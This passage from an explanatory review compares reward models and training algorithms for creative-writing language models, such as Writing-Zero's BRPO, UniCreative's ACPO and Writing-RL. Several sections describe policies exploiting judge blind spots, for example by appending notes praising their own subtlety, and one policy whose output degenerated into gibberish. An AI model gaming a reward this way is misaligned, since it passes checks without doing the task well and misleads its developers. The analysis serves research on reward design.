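The choice of teacher also matters, because judges that learn from another model's critiques seem to stay fairly close to that model's accuracy. The LitBench judge that writes reasons ended up about 2 points above GPT-4.1, whose explanations it had imitated. In RLCS, the largest judge scored 63.1% after imitation, 3 points above its teacher, Gemini. The Writing-Zero judge beat its teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the largest RLCS judge to 68.3%, and the smaller RLCS judges also gained 5 to 6 points. The LitBench judge had no reinforcement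 learning phase, which might have recovered most of the accuracy it lost by writing reasons.

Accuracy scores from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 53.0% on Writing-Zero's creative set, which records the choices of Alibaba's readers, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku got 67.5% on LitBench, which records Reddit votes. Reddit votes are apparently easier to predict, perhaps because a clever twist or a joke wins so many of them. UniCreative trained its judge, AC-GenRM, mostly on LitBench pairs and also tested it on LitBench, so the judge's accuracy there measures how well it predicts Reddit votes.

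This skill may not transfer to other tests. When Fein and colleagues ran their best model on five others, made up largely of machine-written or edited texts, it scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. This matters for training because the drafts a reward model scores during reinforcement learning are also machine-written.

They ran a more encouraging test with human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the scalar model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the story the model had ranked best 56.4% of the time. An earlier version of *LitBench* (2025) adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. Still, 56.4% is modest when the choice is between the stories ranked first and last out of 64. Either the stories were much alike or the model ranked them poorly.

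### Does the more accurate judge train the better writer?

In Writing-Zero, the critique-writing judge was less accurate than the scalar model but trained a policy that scored higher. Jia and colleagues started two policies from the same pretrained model, which scored 1.23 on 211 in-house writing requests. The policy trained with the critique-writing judge reached 3.84, and the one trained with the scalar model reached 2.83. When both policies started from a supervised fine-tuned model instead, their scores were closer, at 3.93 and 3.69 respectively.

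There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, the scores come from another scalar model, which the team trained on preferences for those same 211 requests. The team reports that this model agrees well with human judgments. Second, on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the order is reversed, with the critique-trained policy scoring 8.29 and the scalar-trained one 8.87. The team discounts the 8.87 because that policy's texts had degenerated into gibberish. But the scalar-trained policy was also slightly ahead after supervised fine-tuning, 8.77 against 8.68, and the team doesn't discount that score.

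The second problem is that the experiment changed both the judge and the training algorithm. The scalar model supplied rewards to ordinary GRPO, while the critique-writing judge was paired with a new algorithm that compares drafts with one another. Either change could explain the better result.

Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the reward model and keeping the algorithm and entropy weights fixed. Human readers preferred stories from the policy trained with the more accurate judge in 62.7% of comparisons. The gap in accuracy between the judges was 14 points, compared with 7 in Writing-Zero, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

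Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, make a more general claim, that a reward model's score on their benchmark predicts how well it will train a policy. The conference version of the paper calls the benchmark W²Bench. Its designers took writing requests with five specific requirements on content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answered each request in full, then with one requirement deleted at random, then with two, and so on up to four. The more requirements are missing, the lower the answer should rank, so no readers are needed to rank the texts. The benchmark measures how closely a reward model's ranking of the five answers correlates with this order, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

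Their training method, WRL, uses the same technique, training a scalar reward model on pairs in which one text answers the full request and the other answers a request with requirements missing. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each of three reward models. The policy scored 57.0 on WritingBench before this training.

| Reward model | Score on W²Bench | Policy's score on WritingBench | Policy's score on Arena-Write |
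|---|---|---|---|
| Their own scalar model | 94.6 | 64.4 | 26.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 85.4 | 62.1 | 24.70 |
| Public scalar model (Skywork) | 82.5 | 61.2 | 23.53 |

The three reward models rank in the same order in every column. With only three models, though, the first two columns would match by chance one time in six. The comparison also omits the most interesting alternative, a judge with 72 billion parameters that scored 93.6 on W²Bench, almost as high as the winner.

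A larger difficulty for stories is that the benchmark tests whether a reward model can detect that an answer ignored an instruction. The winning model orders about 97% of pairs correctly, and no judge comes near that on questions of taste. WritingBench also scores how well texts meet requirements of style, format and length, so it's unsurprising that a reward for following instructions raises the score. Ren and colleagues have evidence that accuracy in judging whether instructions were followed predicts gains in following them. This doesn't settle whether an accurate judge of prose trains a better writer, and their winning model writes no critiques.

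*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings. One version learned from a reward model trained on preference data that several language models produced together. The other learned directly from a language model judge that follows written principles refined by adversarial training. Both versions improved on the baselines, but the judge led to better greetings and needed fewer human labels. The two rewards also differ in their data and tuning, so the result favors this judge over this reward model, not judges in general. Greetings are also simpler to write than stories because they have no plot to keep track of.

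### What a judge that is right 57.5% of the time can teach

It may seem strange that so inaccurate a judge can train anything. Suppose that the judge compares the two openings about Elena from the first section, that B is truly better, and that the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1. If the judge is right 57.5% of the time, B's average reward is

$$0.575 \times (+1) + 0.425 \times (-1) = 0.15$$

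and A's is −0.15. A single verdict is nearly worthless, since the typical scatter of a reward around its average is 0.99, more than six times the size of the signal. But the scatter shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and the average stays at 0.15. After $n$ independent comparisons the scatter of the mean is $0.99/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 comparisons the mean has the right sign about 93% of the time.

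The table gives the number of comparisons needed for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero, at which point its sign is correct about 98% of the time. The accuracies come from different tests and are only examples.

| Judge's accuracy | Average reward of the better text | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 54.1% | 0.08 | about 591 |
| 57.5% | 0.15 | about 174 |
| 64.7% | 0.29 | about 42 |
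| 68.3% | 0.37 | about 26 |
| 78% | 0.56 | about 9 |

The 174 comparisons can use different pairs of openings, as long as each pair differs in the same respect, such as a telling object versus a vague emotion. A run with 1,000 prompts and 16 drafts per prompt offers about 15,000 comparisons, many of them between drafts that differ in a respect this general. So a judge with 57.5% accuracy can teach broad qualities of prose, though about four times more slowly than the scalar model with 64.7% accuracy. It will struggle to teach rare qualities. For example, a kind of surprise ending that appears in only a dozen drafts may never get a clear reward.

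Voting is another way to reduce noise. In Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues had the judge write eight critiques for each pair and combined the verdicts. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday texts. If the eight verdicts on a pair had been independent, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, a majority vote would have reached about 66%.

The shortfall means that many of the errors are not random. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 25% of the time on the other half would have an accuracy of 57.5% on single verdicts. With eight votes, it would be almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy would fall to about 53%. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on pairs where the judge is right more than half the time.

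Voting is also inefficient for training at this rate. At 59.2% accuracy, a policy needs about 114 comparisons instead of 174, but each requires eight critiques, for a total of over 900. Using the same number of critiques for single verdicts on new drafts would teach the policy more, although those drafts must also be generated. When Jia and colleagues tried two votes per comparison during training, the policy's score rose from 3.84 to 3.86 on their own test and from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench. They attribute the gains to a more accurate reward, but the gains are small enough that they might disappear in another training run.

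### Errors that more comparisons make worse

The argument for noisy judges assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to anything the policy can control. The first section gave an example of an opening that ends with a note praising its own subtle treatment of grief. If the judge prefers a text with such a note 80% of the time, whatever the quality of the rest, adding the note earns an average reward of 0.6, four times what the policy gets for writing the better opening. More comparisons would not average out this mistake, and would only make the reward for adding the note more consistent.

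An accuracy test could easily miss the flaw. If one text in 50 contains a note, about 4% of the test pairs have a note on one side. The judge will get most of those pairs right when the note is on the better text and most of them wrong when it isn't. The two effects nearly cancel, so measured accuracy falls by only about 0.3 points. Once the policy has learned the trick and puts the note in half of its drafts, the same judge is right on about 54% of pairs instead of 57%.

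The o3 result on WritingPreferenceBench shows how a real judge can err systematically. On 600 Chinese pairs, o3 agreed with the annotators 42.0% of the time, about four standard errors below chance. Random mistakes alone can't push a judge below 50%, so either o3 tends to favor something these annotators disliked, or they favored something it marks down. If o3 were used as a reward model, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the text they preferred would get an average reward of −0.16. A policy trained on that reward would drift away from their taste, and longer training would make the drift more certain.

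Two equally accurate judges can therefore differ in how useful they are for training, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern the policy can learn to exploit. A less accurate judge with scattered mistakes may even train a better writer than a more accurate judge with one large blind spot. This could explain why the policy trained with the scalar model in Writing-Zero ended up producing gibberish, even though that model was the more accurate judge. Or the critique-writing judge may have had just as many blind spots, and the new algorithm may have given the policy less chance to exploit them.

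## How does a model learn from comparisons among its own drafts?

Jia and colleagues call the new algorithm in Writing-Zero Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). A pairwise judge needs a reference text to compare each draft with. In BRPO, the policy writes 16 drafts for a prompt, the algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares the group with it. A draft that scores higher than the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1.

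These numbers serve directly as the advantages, whereas GRPO would first subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. To see the difference, suppose the pairwise judge ranks the four openings from the first section in the order of their scores (9, 7, 7 and 1), with openings 2 and 3 tied. The advantages then depend on which opening the algorithm happens to pick.

| Reference | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Opening 3 | Opening 4 |
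|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opening 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opening 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opening 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

BRPO would discard the top row, because every draft in it gets the same advantage, which gives no information about which draft is better. Over the other three rows, opening 2 averages −0.33 under BRPO and +0.33 under GRPO, because BRPO ignores how far opening 4 fell behind and counts a draft that equals the reference as a loss.

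Because BRPO ignores the size of the gap, one outlier score can't distort the other advantages. But a draft that beats the reference by 7.1 to 7.0 is rewarded as much as one that beats it by 9 to 2, so BRPO can amplify trivial differences, just as GRPO can when it divides by the standard deviation.

### Dropping lopsided groups

BRPO discards a prompt when the verdicts on its drafts are too one-sided, meaning that the absolute value of the group's mean advantage exceeds 0.6. With 16 drafts, 12 wins and 4 losses give (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5, so BRPO keeps the prompt. With 13 wins and 3 losses, the value is 10/16 = 0.625, so BRPO discards it. The same limits apply when losses outnumber wins.

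Jia and colleagues added this filter because the randomly chosen reference is sometimes an outlier, either much better or much worse than the other drafts, or full of some surface feature that the judge overrates. The filter discards the most data when the judge is most consistent. If a perfect judge ranks all 16 drafts without ties and the reference itself gets −1, the filter keeps the group only when the reference ranks between 5th and 13th, so it drops 7 prompts in 16, or 44%. With a judge that flipped a coin for every verdict, it would drop only about 2%.

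The filter offers little protection against a trick that the judge overrates. Suppose one draft in 16 ends with a note praising its own subtlety, and the judge always prefers that draft. If the algorithm picks it as the reference, every other draft loses and the filter drops the group. But 15 times out of 16, the algorithm picks a different draft. The draft with the note then wins its comparison, the other verdicts split as usual, and the policy learns to add such notes.

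### Do the advantages average zero?

Jia and colleagues say that BRPO needs no normalization because its advantages have an expected value of zero. This is right for a single verdict without ties. The draft and the reference come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to win, and verdicts of +1 and −1 balance over many prompts. They may not balance within a group, where 12 wins and 4 losses would average +0.5.

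Three details of the reward rule push the average reward below zero. One is that a tie earns −1, the same as a loss. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a typical draft wins 45% of the time and its average reward is −0.10. The judge can give decimal scores, which should make ties rarer than if it gave only whole numbers.

The formula runs over all 16 drafts, including the reference. Taken literally, it has the judge compare the reference with an identical copy, which would naturally result in a tie and a reward of −1. The algorithm would then make that draft less likely just because it happened to be picked. This shifts the group's average reward by only −1/16, or about −0.06. Li and colleagues, who adopted the random reference for their storytelling model, compare it only with the other drafts.

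Voting has a much larger effect. If the judge votes several times on a pair, a draft must win every vote to earn +1. Take two equally good texts and two independent votes, each no better than a coin flip. The draft wins both votes 25% of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.25 \times (+1) + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.5$$

The table extends this to drafts that differ in quality, using the judge's 57.5% accuracy on creative writing. The last column shows the alternative of giving 0 when the votes disagree, which Jia and colleagues leave as an open question.

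| Draft compared with the reference | One vote | Two votes, split counts as a loss | Two votes, split earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | +0.15 | −0.34 | +0.15 |
| Equal | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Worse | −0.15 | −0.64 | −0.15 |

The gap between the better and the worse draft is about 0.30 in every column, so the second vote doesn't widen it. If split votes earn 0, the average returns to zero and the scatter of a better draft's reward falls from 0.99 to 0.70. This rule seems better, at least if the votes are close to independent. They probably aren't, since eight votes improved the judge's accuracy by less than 2 points. The real average under the stricter rule would therefore lie between −0.5 and 0.

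The constant shift from a negative average cancels out over many drafts, because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one and the policy can't make everything it writes less likely. In a group of 16 drafts, the shift cancels only roughly. The update lowers the probability of those drafts, and some of the freed probability goes to texts that the judge has never compared with anything.

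The stricter rule also interferes with the filter. With two independent votes each, sixteen equally good drafts would average 4 wins and 12 losses, the most lopsided split the filter accepts, so chance alone would push more than two in five such groups over the limit. The main Writing-Zero run avoided these problems by using one vote. The version with two votes scored almost the same, so either the rule did little harm or a slightly more accurate judge made up for it.

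### Why not keep the best draft as the reference?

Jia and colleagues first considered comparing new drafts with the best draft saved from an earlier round. They rejected this because the policy improves during training and soon writes better drafts than the saved one. If 95% of its drafts beat the saved one, a group of 16 would have about 15 wins and 1 loss, for a ratio of (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875, and BRPO's filter would drop the group. Without the filter, nearly every draft would earn +1, so the judge's verdicts would hardly distinguish between them.

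A reference from the current group can't fall behind in this way. It comes from the same version of the policy as the other drafts, so on average it beats half of them, however good the policy has become. It also requires no extra generation and no human author.

Jia and colleagues' other reason is that their judge compares pairs, so finding the best draft in a group would require a ranking, which they say would need a second reward model that scores texts one at a time. This is less convincing, since later systems rank drafts from comparisons alone. Comparing every pair among 16 drafts takes 120 verdicts, against 15 with a single reference, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains AI agents on open-ended tasks, uses tournaments to turn comparisons into a ranking. The top draft gets a reward of 1, the bottom one 0, and the rest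 are evenly spaced between them. With 16 drafts, the reward falls by 1/15 with each place, so the best draft earns more than the sixth best, a difference that comparisons with a single mediocre reference can't capture.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rankings help. The task was to write research reports, not fiction, using web search. The policy wrote 8 reports per prompt, and a judge compared them in small groups against a rubric written for that prompt. The winners earned a point and moved on to the next round. The researchers repeated the tournament up to eight times, with a new random draw each time, and rescaled the total points to between 0 and 1.

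| Reward for the policy | Benchmark score after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Separate scores for each rubric item (the GDPO method) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Every report against every other | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13, so with one overall score per report, the second pass erased the gains from the first. After two passes, though, comparing every pair of reports did no better than scoring each rubric item separately. The tournaments' lead is also less certain than it looks. The researchers tried ten settings, which scored between 46.04 and 55.09 after two passes with no steady pattern, and they used the benchmark results themselves to identify the best one. The same model also judged the reports in training and on the benchmark. The experiment didn't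 test a single random reference, so it doesn't measure what BRPO loses by making fewer comparisons.

*Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, contradicts Writing-Zero more directly. It keeps a fixed set of reference answers that range in quality, and rewards each draft by the share of them it beats. A policy that already beats the weak references can still learn from the strong ones, so the objection to using one saved draft doesn't fully apply to a graded set.

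### Writing-Zero and Writing-R1

Jia and colleagues used BRPO to train two policies. Writing-Zero started from the pretrained Qwen3-32B-Base, and Writing-R1 started from the company's fine-tuned writing model, which reasons before it answers. Most of the data was in Chinese, and the training prompts were unlabelled requests from the company's collection. The table compares both policies with models that had no BRPO training.

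| Model | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Writing-Zero | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.20 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-32B-Instruct | 3.32 | 8.64 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Writing-R1 | 3.93 | 8.68 |

On the in-house test, Writing-Zero went from far behind the fine-tuned models to clearly ahead of them without seeing any example answers. This is the best evidence that a policy can learn to write from comparisons among its own drafts. But the scores come from the team's own reward model, not from readers. On the public benchmark, Writing-Zero stayed behind all three ready-made models, and Writing-R1 led the best of them by only 0.04.

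Human readers also compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 requests. The first was the fine-tuned model it started from. Readers judged Writing-R1 better on 47 requests, worse on 13 and about the same on 106, so reinforcement learning clearly helped. The second was the same starting model trained with the scalar reward model and ordinary GRPO. Here readers judged Writing-R1 better on 28 requests, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would still arise by chance nearly one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the critique-writing judge and BRPO helped more than the standard method.

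### Rules for planning and length

UniCreative, the system from Baidu and two universities, also trains a policy on comparisons among its own drafts, but it combines the judge's verdicts with fixed rules. Wei and colleagues call the method Adaptive Constraint Preference Optimization (ACPO). They start from the idea that an outline helps long texts, such as a novel chapter, but hurts short ones, such as a slogan or a greeting. For example, a model that planned before writing a single slogan about Zen Buddhism produced a six-point plan and then several paragraphs of lecture. Another model wrote a ghost story without a plan and was inconsistent about what time the parlor clock had struck.

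The policy writes six drafts per prompt. Each draft gets its own opponent, chosen at random from the other five, and the program removes any outlines before the judge compares the two. A draft gets a reward of +2 if the judge picks it over its opponent and −2 if not. The judge works from five written criteria, but its prompt tells it to output only the winner's letter, so it writes no critique.

Two penalties can then lower a draft's score. A draft loses 5 points if it plans a short text or fails to plan a long one. It can lose up to 5 more for length, and this penalty grows the further a long text falls below a minimum or a short text exceeds a maximum. Without the cap, one extremely long draft could dominate its group. GRPO then normalizes the totals in the usual way.

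The planning rule outweighs any verdict the judge gives on the writing. Suppose six drafts of a greeting all have an acceptable length. Five obey the rule, and three of those beat their opponents. The model breaks the rule on the sixth by writing an outline first, and the judge also picks that draft over its opponent.

| Draft | Judge | Planning penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
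| Three that obey and win | +2 | 0 | +2 | +0.99 |
| Two that obey and lose | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.84 |
| One that plans and wins | +2 | −5 | −3 | −1.29 |

The winning draft with an outline ends up below the losing drafts without one. Training therefore makes a greeting less likely if the policy planned it, however good the greeting is.

Wei and colleagues trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the scores before and after ACPO. The greetings column is the share of Chinese greetings rated excellent, and the last column is the share of 400 test requests on which the model correctly chose whether to plan or write directly.

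| Policy | WritingBench (out of 100) | Greetings | Right choice about planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.1 → 73.7 | 64.2% → 90.0% | 64.7% → 56.8% |
| 4 billion | 71.4 → 77.4 | 74.0% → 91.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
| 8 billion | 77.1 → 82.4 | 68.0% → 93.6% | 74.5% → 91.4% |

The writing scores improved at every size, and the largest model's greetings slightly outscored those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (93.2%). Both tests are close to the training, though. The researchers wrote some of the training prompts with WritingBench's own method for generating requests, and they trained the judge on preference pairs from the dataset they used to test the greetings. WritingBench also covers far more than fiction, including finance, law and education. Literature and art remained the weakest of its six areas for all three trained models, although the largest gained 7 points there. No run left out the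 judge or the penalties, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gains.

### Did the model learn by itself when to plan?

The training set-up makes it hard to accept Wei and colleagues' claim that the larger models discovered for themselves which tasks need an outline, which they call an "emergent meta-cognitive ability". Every training prompt is labelled long or short, and every draft that ignores the label receives the 5-point penalty. The prompt for generating texts even includes the rule. It requires novels, scripts and reports to begin with an outline, strictly forbids outlines for greetings, mottos and slogans, and gives examples of both.

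On the harder half of the test, where the type of task is less obvious, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 68.5% to 86.4%. One such request is to write a "recipe" for disaster, which sounds like a structured document but calls for a short joke. Handling cases like this takes more than matching words in the instructions, but it is still ordinary generalization, in which the model applies a rule the researchers supplied to new cases.

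The smallest model's result also weakens the claim. Under the same rule and the same penalty, its accuracy fell to 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Wei and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, saying that the model's prose became livelier at the expense of the planning decision. They may be right, but a model that had failed to learn the rule would produce the same result.

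Wei and colleagues' data also cast doubt on the rule itself. They blame the weak greetings of the untrained reasoning models on forced planning. But when they ran the same models without reasoning, the share of greetings rated excellent fell from 68.0% to 43.6% at 8 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 8.4% at 1.7 billion. This doesn't show that outlines help greetings, because free-form reasoning isn't the same as writing an outline, but it doesn't support the idea that thinking ahead spoils them either. They don't report a direct test, which would drop the planning penalty and leave the judge to reward whichever drafts read better. If the policy then stopped outlining greetings and kept outlining novels, it would have learned when to plan from the quality of the results.

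### Winning against weak drafts

The reward measures how a draft compares with others in its group, so a group of bad drafts gets about the same rewards as a group of good ones. If all 16 openings about Elena describe a silent house and a tide of emotion, the ones slightly less clichéd than the reference get +1. If the policy later learns to write 16 openings as good as the one with the doorbell, about half will still get +1 and half −1.

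Yang and colleagues conclude that a tournament reward can't show whether training is working, so they rely on a separate benchmark. Jia and colleagues also used a separate reward model to track Writing-Zero's progress. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, call the rising average reward the strongest evidence that ACPO works. But in ACPO the judge's part of the reward should average zero however well the policy writes, because a draft is as likely to get +2 for beating its rival as −2 for losing. The total can rise only if the drafts incur fewer penalties for planning and length. A rising average therefore shows that the policy is learning those rules, but not whether its prose is improving.

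The average climbed to about +0.3 for the two larger models, which shouldn't be possible if wins and losses balance and every penalty is negative. Even without penalties, drafts would have to win 57.5% of their comparisons against rivals from the same policy to reach +0.3. Position bias could explain this. If the program always shows the draft being scored in the same position, and the judge favors that position, drafts will win more than half the time without being any better.

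Training also doesn't penalize a flaw that all the drafts share, because the judge never compares a draft that has it with a text that doesn't. The policy can unlearn the flaw only if it sometimes produces a draft without it by chance and the judge favors that draft. If the drafts usually open with a feeling and one in 1,000 opens with an object instead, only about one in 63 groups of 16 drafts contains such an opening, and the judge still has to prefer that draft to the reference.

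## What changes when drafts compete with stronger or human-written texts?

A text from outside the group can reveal a flaw that all the drafts share. If the policy's 16 openings all describe a silent house and a tide of emotion, the opening with the doorbell would probably beat all of them. But the policy would learn nothing from losing all 16 comparisons, because GRPO gives every draft an advantage of zero when the rewards are equal. An outside text helps only if some drafts beat it and others don't, so the designer needs references that are better than the policy's usual drafts but that its best drafts can sometimes beat.

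Lei, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Alibaba built a training method around this requirement in *Writing-RL* (2026). They released a first version in June 2025.

### A ladder of references

Before training, the policy and four stronger models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) answer the same writing requests. A critic model built for the WritingBench benchmark scores the answers. Lei and colleagues define a request's learning potential as the best competitor's score minus the policy's score. They discard requests on which every competitor did badly, since those are probably faulty or too hard, and keep the 1,500 with the highest potential from each of two datasets. About a third of the training requests are literary or creative, and most of the rest are academic, business or legal.

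Part of each gap is due to chance. The policy wrote one answer per request, so choosing the largest gaps also selects requests where that answer happened to be unusually poor. A second attempt would often have narrowed the gap without any training.

The five answers to each request are then sorted from worst to best. Qwen-Plus first compares the policy's draft with the worst answer, writes a short explanation and gives a verdict. The draft scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If it wins, the next draft for that request faces the next better answer; otherwise the reference stays the same. Lei and colleagues call this dynamic reference scheduling.

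The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section shows why the strength of the reference matters. Opening A had a score of 0.4 and opening B a score of 1.2. The table gives the chance that each beats references of different strengths.

| Reference | Its score | A wins | B wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | −2.2 | 93.1% | 96.8% | 3.7 points |
| About equal | 0.8 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 points |
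| Much stronger | 3.8 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

B is better than A by the same amount in every row, but the verdicts show this clearly only when the reference is about as good as the two openings. With either of the extreme references, training would need five to six times as many comparisons to detect the difference, allowing for noise.

Most requests may never reach the top of their ladder. Training ran for about 400 steps with 32 drafts per step, or about 12,800 drafts in total. If a run used all 3,000 requests, each came up about four times, and the drafts for a request have to win four times before one meets the fifth reference.

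### The judge and its handicap

Lei and colleagues compared four possible judges with the majority vote of five human annotators on 300 pairs of texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the majority 82% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 76%, Qwen-Plus 75% and GPT-4o 70%. They chose Qwen-Plus because it was cheap and fast, and because GPT and Claude models often serve as judges on benchmarks, so training against them would have biased the evaluation.

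The 75% probably overstates how well Qwen-Plus judges fiction. The guidelines told annotators to focus on correct content and proper use of source materials, which are easier to agree on than matters of taste. Claude's 82% is also well above the 73% that Fein and colleagues measured for the same model on Reddit stories.

The draft always appears second in the judge's prompt. Lei and colleagues expect position bias to favor the reference, which would put extra pressure on the policy. The fixed order also halves the number of comparisons, because the judge doesn't see each pair again in the opposite order.

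The saving is real, but there is probably no extra pressure on the policy. They trained mainly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO in which a second network predicts each draft's reward and the policy learns from the difference between prediction and result. Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time. A draft placed second then wins 40% of the time, and the second network soon predicts 0.4. A win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −0.4, which average to zero at that win rate, just as they would without the handicap. The handicap mainly slows the climb up the ladder.

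Lei and colleagues also don't report whether Qwen-Plus favors the first text. After its imitation phase, the judge in Writing-Zero tended to favor the second text. Such a bias would give the policy undeserved wins and move it up to stronger references too early.

### Competing with strong answers, or imitating them

The clearest result comes from using the same strong reference texts in two ways. Lei and colleagues took models they had already fine-tuned for writing, then either fine-tuned the models further on these texts or trained the models to beat them.

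| Model | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), starting point | 83.71 | 70.24 | 92.56 |
| Imitating the references | 84.23 | 68.89 | 92.88 |
| Competing with the references | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), starting point | 83.75 | 77.70 | 90.67 |
| Imitating the references | 83.98 | 76.70 | 91.53 |
| Competing with the references | 87.11 | 82.67 | 92.09 |

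Imitation hardly changed the scores, though it lowered both models' results for creative writing. Competition raised every score. The WritingBench scores are the least independent, since the critic that assigns them also picked the training requests and ranked the references. But the gains on Creative-Writing-Bench, which has only literary tasks and uses a different judge, are 3 and 5 points.

Imitation may have failed only because the models had already learned most of what they could from it. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with Writing-RL, started from an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training in writing. Fine-tuning by distillation alone raised its WritingBench score from 71.84 to 78.82, reinforcement learning against references alone raised it to 78.42, and doing both raised it to 80.22. The same paper reports a WritingBench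 score of 78.20 for Writing-RL's 7-billion-parameter model, 9 points below the original figure, so scores from different papers aren't comparable even on the same benchmark.

Annotators also compared the trained models with their starting points on 100 requests. Wins exceeded losses by 20 percentage points for one model and 26 for the other. With no ties, a 20-point lead would be borderline statistically significant, and more ties would make the same lead stronger evidence. The requests came from all three benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement was in stories.

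### How much did the outside texts contribute?

Lei and colleagues also trained the Qwen model against fixed references, without the ladder. The starting model scored 83.71 on WritingBench.

| Source of the fixed references | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer for each request | 82.51 |

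A policy that competed only with its own old answers gained 3.1 points, nearly as much as the 3.3 gained by one that competed with Qwen-Plus. Lei and colleagues say that weak references soon stop being useful because the policy beats them too easily, and Jia and colleagues avoided saved drafts in BRPO for the same reason. This may be true in a long run, or for a policy that starts from a pretrained model and has much to improve, but competing with old answers did little harm here.

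Competing against the best answers instead left the policy worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to early rewards being so rare that learning became unstable. The table of win chances makes that plausible, though rare rewards would more readily explain slow learning than a decline.

The policy also scored lower when a judge rated each draft alone, reaching 84.50, about 2.5 points less than when it competed with Qwen-Plus. The ladder added a smaller improvement. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the policy went from 82.17 to 83.41 with the references in mixed order, 83.83 with a simple two-stage schedule and 84.49 with the full ladder. The ladder's 0.66-point advantage over two stages is uncertain because the scores of both schedules varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between evaluation runs.

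Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave almost the same average, 84.30, so the method doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. However, two language models may well share quirks that human readers don't have.

### Human stories as a constraint

Writing-RL used no human-written references. *Right in the Right Way*, a 2026 MIT paper by Damani, Puri and colleagues, used human texts both as opponents and as examples of how people write. They also tested their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), on fixing bugs and solving arithmetic puzzles.

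The story experiment used 25,000 training examples and 200 test examples from WritingPrompts, a dataset of Reddit stories like those in LitBench, and kept only stories that Reddit readers had scored highly. The policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first learned to imitate these stories. During reinforcement learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each draft with the human story for the same prompt, wrote a brief justification and chose one of the two.

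A second model, the discriminator, learns during training to tell human stories from the policy's. It estimates the probability that a person wrote a given story, and the draft's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the judge prefers the draft to the human story} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is that probability. Here is how it might work for four drafts, with invented values. (Damani and colleagues use groups of eight, and they subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.)

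| Draft | Against the human story | $D$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wins | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 2 | Wins | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Loses | 0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Loses | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |

Draft 2 beat the human story but reads like machine writing, so training doesn't reinforce it. Draft 3 could pass for human writing, but it gets no reward for that because the judge rated it below the human story.

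The discriminator discourages whatever the policy does more often than people do. With perfect training, its estimate for a feature would be

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

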